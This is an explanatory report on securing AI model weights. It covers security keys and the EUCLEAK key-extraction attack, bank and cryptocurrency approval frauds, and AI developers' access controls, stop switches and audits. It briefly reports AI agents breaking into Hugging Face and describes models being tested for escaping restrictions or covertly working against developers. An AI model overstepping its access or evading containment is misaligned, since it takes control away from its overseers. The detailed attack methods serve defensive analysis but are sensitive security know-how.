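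The protection depends on the browser having the right name for the site, which it checks using certificates like those DigiNotar's intruder forged. An attacker who had a forged certificate for the real site and could redirect the engineer's traffic could collect a signature containing the correct name and relay it. NIST therefore considers channel binding more secure. In this method, the device also signs a value unique to the encrypted connection. Since the attacker has one connection to the engineer and another to the real site, a signature made for the first fails on the second. US government smartcards work this way. Forged certificates are much rarer than false login pages, and NIST accepts both methods as resistant to phishing.

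Google provided the best-known early evidence that security keys work outside the laboratory. Lang and colleagues (2016) found that Google's employees logged in faster with a key than with a typed one-time code, and failed less often. In 2019 Google compared the login challenges it gives ordinary users. Codes sent by text message stopped all automated bots, 96 percent of bulk phishing and 76 percent of targeted attacks. For prompts on the user's phone, the figures were 100, 99 and 90 percent. Targeted phishing did not succeed against any user who relied only on security keys during the study. People who choose to carry a security key may be more careful than others, so the keys may not explain all of this result. The figures for prompts also predate the 2022 attack on Uber, and attackers have had time since 2019 to improve their methods.

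### The current standard

NIST sorts logins into three assurance levels. The table gives the main differences in the 2025 guidelines.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors | One | Two | Two, including a cryptographic key |
| Resistance to phishing | Optional | Site must offer it | Compulsory |
| Deliberate act by the user, such as a touch | Optional | Recommended | Compulsory |
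| Private key that can leave its hardware | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Recommended maximum session | 30 days | 24 hours, or 1 hour idle | 12 hours, or 15 minutes idle |

A security key can meet Level 3 when used with a PIN or a password. A passkey that a phone backs up to its owner's cloud account resists fake sites just as well but cannot meet Level 3, because someone who takes over the account may be able to copy the passkey. Level 3 also requires that what the server stores be useless to a thief, which rules out shared seeds like those in RSA's tokens.

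Level 3 is a sensible minimum for anyone who can export model weights, but it covers only the login. An attacker can bypass even a perfect login by attacking what comes before or after it.

### Stealing the session

After the engineer logs in, the server gives her browser a cookie, a secret string that the browser sends with every later request so that she doesn't have to touch her device each time. Usually, whoever presents the cookie gets her access. Malicious software on her laptop can copy it and send it to an attacker, who never has to deal with the security key at all. (Storm-0558, which forged login tokens with Microsoft's key, also skipped the login, but it didn't need a victim's laptop.)

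NIST's time limits reduce the damage. If an attacker steals a Level 3 cookie an hour after login, the session should end within 11 hours, but that is still plenty of time to file one export request. The 15-minute idle limit helps less, because the attacker can keep the session active.

A company can require the engineer to touch her token again when she files the request. A stolen cookie is not enough for an attacker on another computer, because he doesn't have the token. This corrects the mistake at DigiNotar, where a single card insertion authorized everything that followed. The extra touch doesn't stop malicious software that stays on the engineer's laptop and waits for her next touch.

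### Spare keys and weaker ways in

If the login page also accepts a text-message code, the false site can tell the engineer that her security key isn't working and ask for a code. At Level 2, a site must offer a phishing-resistant login but may keep the alternatives. NIST tells federal agencies, however, to require phishing-resistant logins for their own staff. Google's result for security keys also applied to people who used only those keys. An AI developer that gives its administrators security keys gains much less from them if it still accepts the old codes for convenience.

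Employees sometimes lose their security keys, and a company that accepts no other login method needs a way to restore their access. If its help desk resets an account for anyone who can give an employee's name and date of birth, an attacker can bypass the security key by claiming to have lost it. NIST recommends that users keep at least two separate means of logging in, so that they rarely need a reset. An administrator with a second security key in a safe can use it to cancel the lost one and register a replacement.

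Registering a device is also risky. Under NIST's rules, a person adding one must first log in at the level the new device will support or the highest level the account already supports, whichever is lower. The site must also notify the account's owner through a separate channel. But an account that has only used one-time codes supports Level 2 at most, so an attacker who has relayed one code could register his own security key and then log in at Level 3. A developer switching its administrators to security keys can avoid this by handing over and registering the first keys in person.

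Someone who finds a lost security key usually needs its PIN to use it. NIST requires a PIN of at least four characters and allows no more than ten wrong tries in a row before the device locks. Ten guesses have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a random four-digit PIN and a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a six-digit one. The limit on tries does not help if a thief can extract the private key from the device without guessing the PIN.

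### EUCLEAK

A security key depends on its chip never revealing the private key. Roche (2024) showed in *EUCLEAK* that someone who held a YubiKey 5, from the most widespread series of security keys, for a few minutes could extract the private key from its chip. The flaw was in software from the chip's manufacturer, Infineon, and affected ECDSA, the signature method that FIDO2 devices normally use.

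To sign a message, the device picks a secret random number *k* and derives a second number *r* from it. With *h* as the hash of the message, *d* as the private key and *N* as a fixed public number, it computes

*s* = *k*<sup>−1</sup>(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

and publishes *r* and *s*. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange this to get the private key:

*d* = *r*<sup>−1</sup>(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*

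With *N* = 17, a private key of 11, *k* = 3, *r* = 2 and *h* = 5, the sum in brackets is 5 + 2 × 11 = 27, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 17. (In real ECDSA, *r* is calculated from *k* using a curve.) Dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 3 × 6 = 18 leaves 1, so *s* is 10 × 6 = 60, which leaves 9. A thief who knows *k* computes 3 × 9 − 5 = 22, which leaves 5, then divides by 2 in the same way to get the private key, 11.

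Infineon's software took slightly different amounts of time to compute *k*<sup>−1</sup> depending on the numbers involved. Roche placed a probe next to the chip, recorded its electromagnetic emissions while it signed, and worked out *k* from the timing. The flaw had gone undetected for 14 years, through about 80 security evaluations at the most demanding levels.

An attacker would have to steal the victim's password if the site asks for one, take the security key without the victim noticing, open its case, record signatures for a few minutes and put the device back. Roche estimated that the equipment costs about €10,000. His own oscilloscope added about €30,000, but he thought a cheaper one would have been enough. The calculation afterward took about 24 hours, and he expected more engineering could bring it under one hour. The attacker could then use a copy of the key to log in to that account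 until the owner canceled the original. In 2021 Roche's firm, NinjaLab, broke an older Google security key, but that attack needed the device for about ten hours.

Opening the key's case may be the hardest part of the attack to hide. A colleague of Roche's destroyed some models when he took apart the whole YubiKey 5 series without much care. A victim whose key comes back damaged, or doesn't come back, has a reason to cancel it. NinjaLab and the manufacturer said that people were still safer with an affected key than without one. This is right for most users, because anyone can send them a fake login page but few people can borrow their keys. It is less reassuring for an administrator at an AI developer, whose colleagues may have access to her desk and whose adversaries may include foreign intelligence services.

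The attack has also become easier to repeat. Roche's research took two years, but Kondziela (2025) reported in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* that a team at the security firm NCC Group, working from Roche's published method, reproduced the attack in two weeks with equipment it had partly built. Any later attacker would also have that method to work from.

Yubico replaced Infineon's software with its own in firmware version 5.7, which it began shipping in May 2024. Owners can't update older devices. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) argued that allowing updates could introduce new vulnerabilities, and it offered no general replacement program. It suggested shorter login sessions instead, partly because people who use their key more often notice sooner that it is missing. To eliminate the flaw, a developer has to check the firmware version of every administrator's key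 and buy replacements for the older ones.

Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2025-02* (2025) disclosed a different, much less serious flaw. When a YubiKey has to verify its user, the computer sends a check value with each command. This value is 32 bytes long in the newer version of the protocol, but affected devices checked only 16 bytes. Guessing 16 random bytes would still take on the order of 2<sup>128</sup> tries, and Yubico rated the severity as low.

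### One flaw in several products

EUCLEAK also affected older versions of the YubiHSM 2, a small hardware security module (HSM) from the same company. A developer could have bought security keys for its administrators and an HSM for its servers, counted them as separate checks, and had the same faulty software in both. The practical danger was limited, because an attacker would need physical possession of the HSM and a login with permission to use its signing keys. The flaw also exposed ECDSA signing keys, while a key that encrypts a file of weights would normally be of another type. Buying from a different company would not necessarily have helped. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* disclosed the same vulnerability in its iShield Key 1. A buyer has to know whose chips and software are inside two devices to judge whether they are independent.

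The flaw also weakened the usual defense against counterfeit keys. Manufacturers put an attestation key in each device, and the device uses it to sign a statement of its make and model when the owner registers it. Companies can use this statement to reject unknown devices. Yubico acknowledged that someone who extracted an attestation key from an affected YubiKey could build a fraudulent one that passed the check. If an attacker slipped the fraudulent key into a delivery to an AI developer, an administrator might register a device whose private keys the attacker already knew. EUCLEAK requires physical access to a device, but an attacker who needs only an attestation key could buy a YubiKey and take it apart at home.

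### What a touch proves

An ordinary security key has no screen, only a light and a place to touch. Suppose the engineer's laptop is infected and a window appears saying that her email session has expired. She touches her key, but the malicious software has sent it a challenge from the company's login server for a new session on the export system. Her touch makes the key sign that challenge, which opens the session. The domain name in the signature is correct because the company uses one login site for email and exports. Every check at step 4 passes, and the log records a Level 3 login by the right person with a deliberate touch.

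The engineer knows that she used her device. She is mistaken about what for, and the device has no way of telling her.

A phone prompt can do better in this respect because it has room to name the app and the location of the login. But that description may be based on what an attacker's server sent, and malicious software can infect the phone, which is a general-purpose computer. An approver needs one device that combines a trusted display with the binding that the security key's stronger cryptography provides. Banks and the makers of cryptocurrency wallets have tried to build one.

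## Payments and cryptocurrency from 2016 to 2026: approvals that hid what was approved

Before banks gave customers devices for approving payments, they required two employees to handle each large payment. One, called the maker, enters the payment, and the other, called the checker, compares the entry with the paperwork and releases it. Software usually enforces this rule, known as maker-checker control, by refusing to let one account do both jobs, but it can't detect whether one person is using both accounts.

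The division also lets each employee blame someone else. In a case before the Patna High Court (2026), an office assistant at a rural Indian bank was accused of taking part in a fraud that used forged certificates. He argued that he was only the maker, and that higher officials had to verify and approve every payment.

### Bangladesh Bank

In February 2016 thieves took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank after trying to take nearly $1 billion. The fullest account is an affidavit, published by the US Department of Justice, in which the FBI attributes the theft to North Korean hackers. Its claims are allegations, not court findings. The bank kept dollars at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and moved them by sending instructions over Swift, a network that banks use to exchange payment messages.

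The hackers began in January 2015 by posing as a job applicant and emailing links to a résumé, which at least three of the bank's computers tried to download. The file probably carried the malware that let the hackers in, and by March they had a hidden way into the network. On 29 January 2016 they tried at least four times to log in to the machine that ran the bank's Swift software. One attempt used the name of a South American currency exchange they were also targeting, apparently because they had mixed up their victims.

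The attackers eventually obtained genuine logins. An official inquiry found that malware had copied the user IDs and passwords of two officials, according to the Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper. Swift (2016) sent its customers a notice describing two such attacks without naming the banks. In both, the attackers had credentials that let them create, approve and submit messages, so they could act as both maker and checker. The Federal Reserve received properly authenticated instructions from Bangladesh Bank's own system.

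Some banks also checked their payments against confirmations printed or stored after sending. The hackers' malware interfered with those records too. In the second attack that Swift described, it posed as the program that staff used to read PDF confirmations and hid the fraudulent payments. An employee could have checked every line and found nothing wrong, because the attackers controlled what the screen showed.

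The receiving bank in Sri Lanka stopped one transfer of $20 million. The malware in Bangladesh could not alter what that bank saw of the payment.

### Punjab National Bank

Punjab National Bank, a large Indian bank, reported in early 2018 that staff at one Mumbai branch had issued unauthorized guarantees for companies linked to the jeweler Nirav Modi. Each guarantee promised an overseas bank that Punjab National Bank would repay a loan if the customer did not.

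The *GOI v. Nirav Modi judgment* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2022), from Modi's extradition case, records a manager's evidence on the proper procedure for issuing a guarantee. The customer applied with import documents. The branch head approved the guarantee if the customer had enough credit, and otherwise required a cash deposit of 110 percent. Staff then sent a Swift message to the overseas bank and recorded the guarantee in the main accounting system. But the overseas bank paid based on the Swift message, which could be sent without an accounting entry, so anyone able to send it could skip the approval and leave the debt off the books.

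Indian investigators allege that officials did this for 1,214 guarantees between 2011 and 2017. The firms used new loans to repay old ones. The last 150 guarantees, issued between February and May 2017, went unpaid and cost the bank about 65 billion rupees ($1 billion).

According to Astro Awani's *Eyes wide shut*, a press account of the investigators' court filings, deputy manager Gokulnath Shetty logged in with passwords that let him fill two roles in the Swift system, including the sender's. A more junior official could at least sometimes do the same. Oman Observer's *Officials illegally accessed Level-5 SWIFT password, shared with firm* (2018) reports that Shetty told investigators he had also given a high-level password to employees and directors of Modi's company. If so, the customer could have approved his own guarantees, but a newspaper's report of a police interview is weaker evidence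 than the court filings.

No verdict supports either account. Modi told the bank that his firms had used the guarantees as a normal facility for at least eight years. The English court had to decide only whether he had a case to answer, and in March 2026 judges refused to reopen his appeal, according to 3 Raymond Buildings' *Nirav Modi application to reopen extradition appeal refused* (2026). Verdictum's *He Is Aged 65 And Incarcerated Almost For 6 Years Awaiting Trial* reports that a court granted Shetty bail after he had spent almost six years in jail awaiting trial.

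India's central bank had warned banks about a similar fraud in August 2016, six months before the first of the 150 unpaid guarantees. According to Special CBI Court, Mumbai's *Order Below Exhibit No. 517* (2025), it told them to consider connecting Swift to their accounting systems and requiring a third level of authorization for large transactions. A third level would have added little at a branch where people shared passwords, since the same person could have filled that role as well. A connection that blocked any message without a matching accounting entry would have been much harder to evade. (The court discharged a former executive director whom prosecutors had accused of ignoring the warning, so he will not stand trial on those charges.)

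Inspectors visited the branch ten times between 2010 and 2017 and reported no problems, according to the bank's internal report, which Onmanorama (2018) describes. The fraud came to light only after Shetty retired in May 2017. When the firms requested new guarantees in January 2018, the bank asked for cash and for proof that anyone had ever approved the arrangement.

### Tying a code to one payment

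Bank customers face a related problem because their computers may be infected. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires banks to generate a code for most electronic payments from at least two independent elements, such as a password and a phone. The code must be specific to the amount and the payee, and the payer must see both. Changing either voids the code, and the bank may accept it only once.

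Suppose a customer wants to pay €400 to her plumber, whose account is number 12. Her bank and the app on her phone share two secret numbers, 23 and 41, and the bank picks a new number for each payment, in this case 17. The app multiplies the amount by 23 and the account number by 41, adds 17 and keeps the remainder after division by 1,009:

23 × 400 + 41 × 12 + 17 = 9,709, which leaves 628.

After she approves, malware on her laptop changes the payee to account 75. The bank repeats the calculation for the payment it has received:

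23 × 400 + 41 × 75 + 17 = 12,292, which leaves 184.

The codes don't match, so the bank rejects the payment. (Anyone who saw a few of these codes could work out the secrets. Real systems use one-way functions or digital signatures.)

The malware could instead change the payee before the bank asks for approval. The code would then match the altered payment, so it wouldn't stop it. But her phone would show €400 going to account 75, and she could refuse. She needs the code to stop changes made after her approval and the display to catch changes made before it. The display protects her only if she reads it and the malware hasn't reached her phone.

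The phone is the weaker part of this arrangement. The regulation allows banks to use general-purpose devices if the banks reduce the risk of compromise, for example by running the approval software in a protected area of the phone. The European Banking Authority has also said that the payer's device need not calculate the code, so a bank's server can calculate it and send it to the customer with a description of the payment. The description then comes from the bank that will carry out the payment and doesn't depend on the customer's laptop.

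An authentication code protects only the fields it covers. The European Banking Authority's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* (2019) records a question about whether the code could cover just a meaningful part of the payee's identifier. If it covered only the last four digits of an account number, a thief's account would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching the real payee's, and a thief who could open many accounts might find a match.

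For a batch of payments, the regulation requires a code specific to the total and to the payees. Read literally, it doesn't require the code to link each amount to its payee. If a company approves €1,000 for one supplier and €9,000 for another, an attacker could swap the two amounts without changing the total or the list of payees. An AI developer could create the same weakness by having approvers sign a list of checkpoints and a list of destinations without specifying which checkpoint goes where.

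The regulation also lets banks skip the code for payees on a list of trusted beneficiaries, although the customer must use strong authentication to add a payee to the list. A company with a list of approved export destinations should guard additions at least as carefully as exports, because tricking someone into adding one destination could let through every later export to it.

### Bybit: three valid signatures on the wrong request

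In a multi-signature wallet, a program called a smart contract controls the cryptocurrency and acts only when enough people have signed. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept a large reserve in such a wallet. According to NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, at least three signers had to approve each transaction. They reviewed requests on a web page run by Safe{Wallet}, a widely used service.

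On 21 February 2025 the signers for Bybit's reserve wallet approved what looked like a routine transfer to a wallet the company used for everyday business. Their approval actually gave thieves control of the reserve wallet, and they emptied it. The loss was about $1.5 billion, or $1.4 billion according to some reports.

Five days later, Bybit released preliminary reports from the security firms Sygnia and Verichains. Sygnia, quoted in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, found that hackers had apparently taken over a Safe developer's computer. It named them as the Lazarus Group, which the FBI also blames for the Bangladesh Bank theft. In its own report, summarized in CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability*, Safe agreed that the attackers got in through a compromised machine.

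The hackers added their code to Safe's web page on 19 February, and it stayed dormant for almost two days, according to Coinspeaker's *Safe{Wallet} Under Fire*. It acted only on transactions from certain addresses, including Bybit's, so someone testing the page with another wallet would have seen it work normally. Hacken, a blockchain security firm, explains that the code changed the transaction during signing and altered the data on the signers' screens.

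| | What the page showed | What the signers signed |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Bybit's everyday wallet | A contract that the attackers controlled |
| Operation | An ordinary transfer | Run that contract's code with the wallet's own authority |
| Result | Bybit moves some of its money | The attackers control the wallet |

The signers approved an operation called a delegatecall, which carries the same danger as the "python3 setup.py" prompt because the approver sees at most a reference to the code.

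Several checks worked as designed. The signatures were genuine and came from the right people, so the attackers didn't need to steal a private key. The wallet waited until it had enough signatures. Binding worked too, because the wallet carried out the same instruction that the signers had signed.

The signers all failed because they relied on the same page. Investigators found the altered code in files saved by the browsers of three signers, according to Digital Money Box's *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*. Raising the quorum would not have helped, because a fourth or fifth signer using that page would have seen the same false transfer.

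People who control large wallets often keep their private keys in hardware wallets, small devices that sign transactions and, unlike ordinary security keys, usually have a screen. The screen is a trusted display only if the device can translate the instruction into something its owner understands. Otherwise, it may show a long string of characters that the owner has no practical way to check. Approving such a request is called blind signing, and it means trusting the web page. A hardware wallet would have exposed the Bybit request only if its screen had shown the true destination and operation and the signer had understood them.

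### Drift: approvals that did not expire

Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency exchange on the Solana network, lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026. Any two members of its five-person council could approve an administrative change. According to BlockSec, a blockchain security firm, the attacker used phishing or misleading requests to get two members to sign harmful instructions, then kept the signed instructions for later use.

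A Solana transaction normally expires about 90 seconds after someone prepares it. *Drift Protocol Exploit*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the attackers used a durable nonce, a feature that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely. The feature has legitimate uses, such as collecting signatures from people in different time zones. At Drift, it left the council members with no control over when their approvals would take effect.

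On 23 March, after earlier preparations, the attackers began creating the special accounts that durable nonces require, according to Four Pillars, a cryptocurrency research firm. A few days later Drift replaced its approval arrangement, and the attackers obtained the signatures they needed under the new one. On 1 April they submitted two signed transactions about a second apart and took over as administrator. They then set the exchange to accept a nearly worthless token as security for loans, inflated its price, relaxed the withdrawal limits and borrowed real assets against it.

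Drift had not published a full account when BlockSec wrote, so it's unclear what the two members saw. Four Pillars refers to compromised administrative keys, which normally suggests theft, but it also describes signatures obtained in advance. Either way, the exchange received the two valid council approvals it required, and nobody had to break its code.

### What the approver must see and what the signature must cover

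At Bybit the requester was honest, but the signers did not control the page that displayed the request. Each approver therefore needs a trusted display and an independent way to decode the request. One signer could have copied the raw transaction to a separate computer, decoded it with another supplier's software and compared the result with the page. The comparison would have revealed the wrong destination, and the wallet could not have acted without enough signatures.

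The signature must cover every field that affects the result. For a payment, these include the payee's full identity, the amount and the currency. The Bybit case shows that the type of operation must also be covered, and the Drift case shows the same for an expiry time. For an export of model weights, the approver should sign a hash of the checkpoint file as well as its name, because someone who controls the storage system could put a different file under the same name. The destination should include the public key that will encrypt the copy, so that nobody else can read it if the network sends it to the wrong place. A request to run a script with administrative rights is equivalent to a delegatecall, and the approver should refuse it unless someone has read the script and the signature covers its contents.

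### Remedies and the evidence for them

Readable signing replaces the string of characters with a description of the transaction, such as "give control of this wallet to the following address". The device must translate each kind of instruction reliably. If it fetches the translation from the same web page that sent the request, an attacker who controls the page can change both the request and the translation. After the theft, Safe rebuilt its infrastructure and reopened in stages. This removed the altered code but did not by itself give signers a second source of information about what they were signing.

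In September 2016, Swift introduced daily reports compiled from its own records of banks' messages, according to its *Helping customer detect fraudulent payments* (2016). Staff could compare these with their local records even if malware had altered the local copies. The reports arrive after the messages have gone, so they help only if staff read them in time to cancel a transfer. Staff might not have done so during the Bangladesh Bank theft, which the thieves timed for a weekend. In the same year, Swift announced 16 mandatory security controls for all its customers and 11 advisory ones.

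The FBI affidavit offers some evidence that banks can catch these attacks. It mentions other banks that the same group had entered, where someone detected the intrusion before any money moved or the banks eventually reversed the transfers. But it doesn't identify the controls responsible, so it is not evidence for Swift's measures in particular.

A delay between approval and execution gives people time to notice a mistake and cancel. Two small cryptocurrency sites report that Drift had recently removed its delay. TrendFlows' *A Six-Month Con, a Twelve-Minute Heist* says that administrative changes had previously waited 24 to 72 hours, and QuiverCrypto says that the arrangement introduced on 26 March had no delay. If they are right, the theft came within a week of the change. That timing fits the idea that the delay had been an obstacle, but the attackers had begun preparing before Drift removed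 it and may have had a plan for getting around it. Even a three-day delay helps only if someone outside the deceived group is watching the queue and can cancel.

For approvals that stay valid for too long, Cyber Management Alliance's *Drift Protocol Hack Explained* recommends shorter validity periods, fresh validation before execution and monitoring of unused approvals. These measures follow directly from how the theft worked, but the consultancy's advice is not based on a trial.

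Spending limits restrict the damage from a bad approval. If a $1.5 billion wallet could release only $50 million a day, emptying it would take 30 days. But Bybit's signers had approved a change of control, and whoever controls a wallet may be able to remove its limit. Drift's attackers similarly used their new administrative powers to relax the withdrawal protections. A bad approval therefore shouldn't be enough to remove the limit. One way to ensure this is to require a larger quorum and a long delay for any change to the limit or the list of signers.

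An AI developer can adopt the delay more easily than the limit. Security staff can use a day's wait to check an export request against records that the requester can't edit. Limiting the number of exports helps much less than limiting payments, because a thief needs only one copy.

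## What AI developers have adopted since 2024

By 2024 several AI companies had published policies that promised stronger security for more dangerous models. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report, noted that these policies did not yet specify the measures and proposed a set of its own. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies, catalogued 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop.

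### RAND's five levels

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table gives the measures closest to the three-part scheme.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login; encryption of weights where practical |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Stronger login for sensitive operations, for example with security keys; a key management system for all encryption keys; weights only on servers |
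| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people; fewer people with access; software interfaces that make copying difficult |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Encryption of weights while in use; hardware limits on the rate of output; a delay for review |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; no alternative way to recover keys |

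A developer at Level 2 has hardware tokens and cryptographic keys but not human approval. RAND did not include insiders among the attackers that Level 2 should stop, although it called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Level 3 adds multi-person approval, an insider threat program and a second, independent layer of security. The number of independent layers rises to four at Level 4 and eight at Level 5.

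RAND thought that no developer could reach Level 5 with 2024 technology. The missing equipment included a device like an HSM with an interface designed for AI models. Unlike an ordinary HSM, which protects only the key, this device could presumably keep the weights inside and release only the model's answers.

The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. As a compromise, RAND proposed giving most staff a restricted interface that lets them use a model without being able to copy it.

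The number of authorized people matters even when every export needs two of them. Suppose one authorized person in 1,000 would help a thief (another invented rate), and any two can export the weights together. In a group of 20, the chance that at least two would help is about 0.0002. In a group of 1,000, it is about 0.26, because the thief has far more pairs to choose from. Requiring a second approver therefore protects the weights much less when 1,000 people can fill the role than when 20 can.

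RAND's levels were expert estimates, which it described as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts agreed closely about Levels 1 and 2 but much less about the higher ones. A few thought Level 3 would already stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

### A draft standard for Level 5

Thiergart and colleagues turned the highest level into more specific requirements in March 2026. Their task force wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, so this first version mainly covers what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The acknowledgments include the head of security at OpenAI and the deputy head of security at Anthropic, but according to the draft, being listed does not imply endorsement.

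The draft goes further than RAND's summary on human approval. Two people must authorize any operation on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian, the highest of five ranks that a company assigns to its staff according to their access. Custodians must be interviewed, disclose their past in detail and be screened again every 13 months. They also accept close monitoring of their work on protected systems and restrictions on what they may do after leaving the company.

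The draft relies on screening custodians rather than specifying how many there should be. It acknowledges that a private company may need the government's help to vet people well enough against a hostile state.

It also contains no rule on which login token staff should carry, since it supplements NIST's catalogue and leaves much to other standards. Its rules on keys concern the chips that run the models. Each chip must store its keys where the host computer cannot read them, even if an attacker fully controls that computer. The chips available in early 2026 did not meet this standard. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended partly on the host's processor, and commercial suppliers did not claim to protect against physical attacks.

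Within the area that holds the weights, nobody may type commands and run them immediately. Developers must test and sign all code before it enters. This removes the easiest way for an administrator to use approval for one task to carry out another, because the system runs the code that others have examined rather than commands typed after they approve. Outside that area, AI models may write and run research experiments without full human review, but only in confined environments with few privileges.

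Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer would certify that its buildings meet the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. The same doubt applies to nearly everything developers have published about their access controls.

### OpenAI's accounts, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024 OpenAI described how it secures the infrastructure on which it trains models. Employees request access to stored weights through an internal service called AccessManager, which sends the request to approvers designated by policy. Access to the weights requires more than one approval and expires after a set time. OpenAI had also added GPT-4 to the service to suggest roles that give employees the access they need and as little else as possible.

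This kind of approval gives an employee access to a storage area for a period. During that time, she could copy a different checkpoint from the one she mentioned in her request, unless another control covers each copy. The approval is more like the smartcard at DigiNotar, which activated a signing key for every request that followed, than a signature on one payment.

OpenAI (2026) published a further account, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to explain how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists encryption, multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights. These terms cover a wide range of practices. Multi-factor authentication can mean a security key or a code sent by text message, and multi-party approval can mean two colleagues on one team or five people in separate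 departments.

OpenAI tightened its controls after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company reduced standing privileges, the permissions an account holds all the time. If an engineer needs model weights for two hours a week and has access only then, her account can reach them about 1 percent of the time. A thief who takes over the account at a random moment will usually be unable to reach the weights, although he can wait until she has access or request it in her name.

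OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and it was working to improve how it collected and monitored security logs. It paused work in which models could run code or reach the internet from research clusters, then reviewed workloads one by one before letting them resume. This was an unusually demanding form of human approval because workloads stayed off by default. The company acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research.

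OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and then to public release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape the restrictions.

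Most of the measures the post describes are meant to contain the models. A review board that decides whether a model is safe to release may have no say in whether a single administrator can copy its weights. Decisions about copying weights come up more often than release decisions and need different evidence.

Exporting a model should require consent, but stopping one does not. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitoring system flagging a concern. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If they remain unsure, the activity stops, just as an export should be refused when there is doubt.

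A system called Control Room carries out the stop. It halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of receiving the instruction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to provide their own off switch. If staff took all the time the August targets allowed, Control Room would receive the instruction after about an hour. Making it faster would therefore hardly shorten the total time, and requiring a second signature on the stop order could only add to it.

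### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Its report on the activation described more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization for access to model weights, a rule that staff computers may run only approved programs, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights.

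Anthropic's ASL-3 differs from RAND's Level 3 despite the similar name. Anthropic bases its levels on the danger a model poses and uses them to prescribe both security and restrictions on the model's use, while RAND bases its levels on the attacker and covers only theft.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. The 2025 versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommend security in line with Level 2 for models that could give substantial help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks. They recommend Level 3 for a model that could greatly accelerate AI research, and Level 4 for one that could automate it. These are goals, and an outsider can't tell from them how many people at Google can read a model's weights or whether any of those people can act alone.

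### What outsiders have checked

Almost all the published evidence that AI developers require multi-person approval for access to model weights comes from the companies' own statements rather than from independent testing.

OpenAI's framework cites SOC 2 Type II evaluations in support of its security program. In such an evaluation, an accounting firm examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. This is better evidence than a description of the controls alone. But the company helps define which systems and controls the evaluation covers, and usually shows the report only to customers under a confidentiality agreement. A reader who knows only that the evaluation took place can't tell whether the accountants tested any exports of weights.

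Auditors could test the control fairly easily. They could take the storage system's list of every time someone read or copied the weights and check that two valid approvals came before each one. They could also ask an administrator to try an export alone and see whether the system refuses. The list would have to come from a source that administrators can't edit, or the exports that matter most might be missing.

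In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' behavior, and Goodfire will analyze models while they train. None of the four assignments is an audit of who can copy the weights.

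The assessors will also need some of that access. OpenAI said in ITPro that, depending on the evaluation, assessors receive the kinds of checkpoints, source code and training data its own researchers use. If that means direct access to the files, every assessor is another person a thief could deceive or recruit. A restricted interface like the one RAND proposed would let most assessors test a model without being able to copy it.

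### Does Anthropic meet its own standard?

In early 2025, Anthropic's policy was that ASL-3 security would withstand organized criminals, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees, among others. This commitment did not cover states that target the company specifically. Shortly before activating ASL-3, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders, by which it meant people who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights.

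Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard days before having to meet it. His objection has merit because the people Anthropic excluded are those best placed to steal a model, and those whom two-party authorization is meant to restrain. Anthropic kept two-party authorization but no longer promised that it would be enough to stop them.

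One defense of the new wording, though not of its timing, is that a promise to stop every insider would have been false. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and even RAND's Level 3 requires only that a system can likely thwart them. Admitting the gap also gives outsiders more accurate information than claiming to have closed it.

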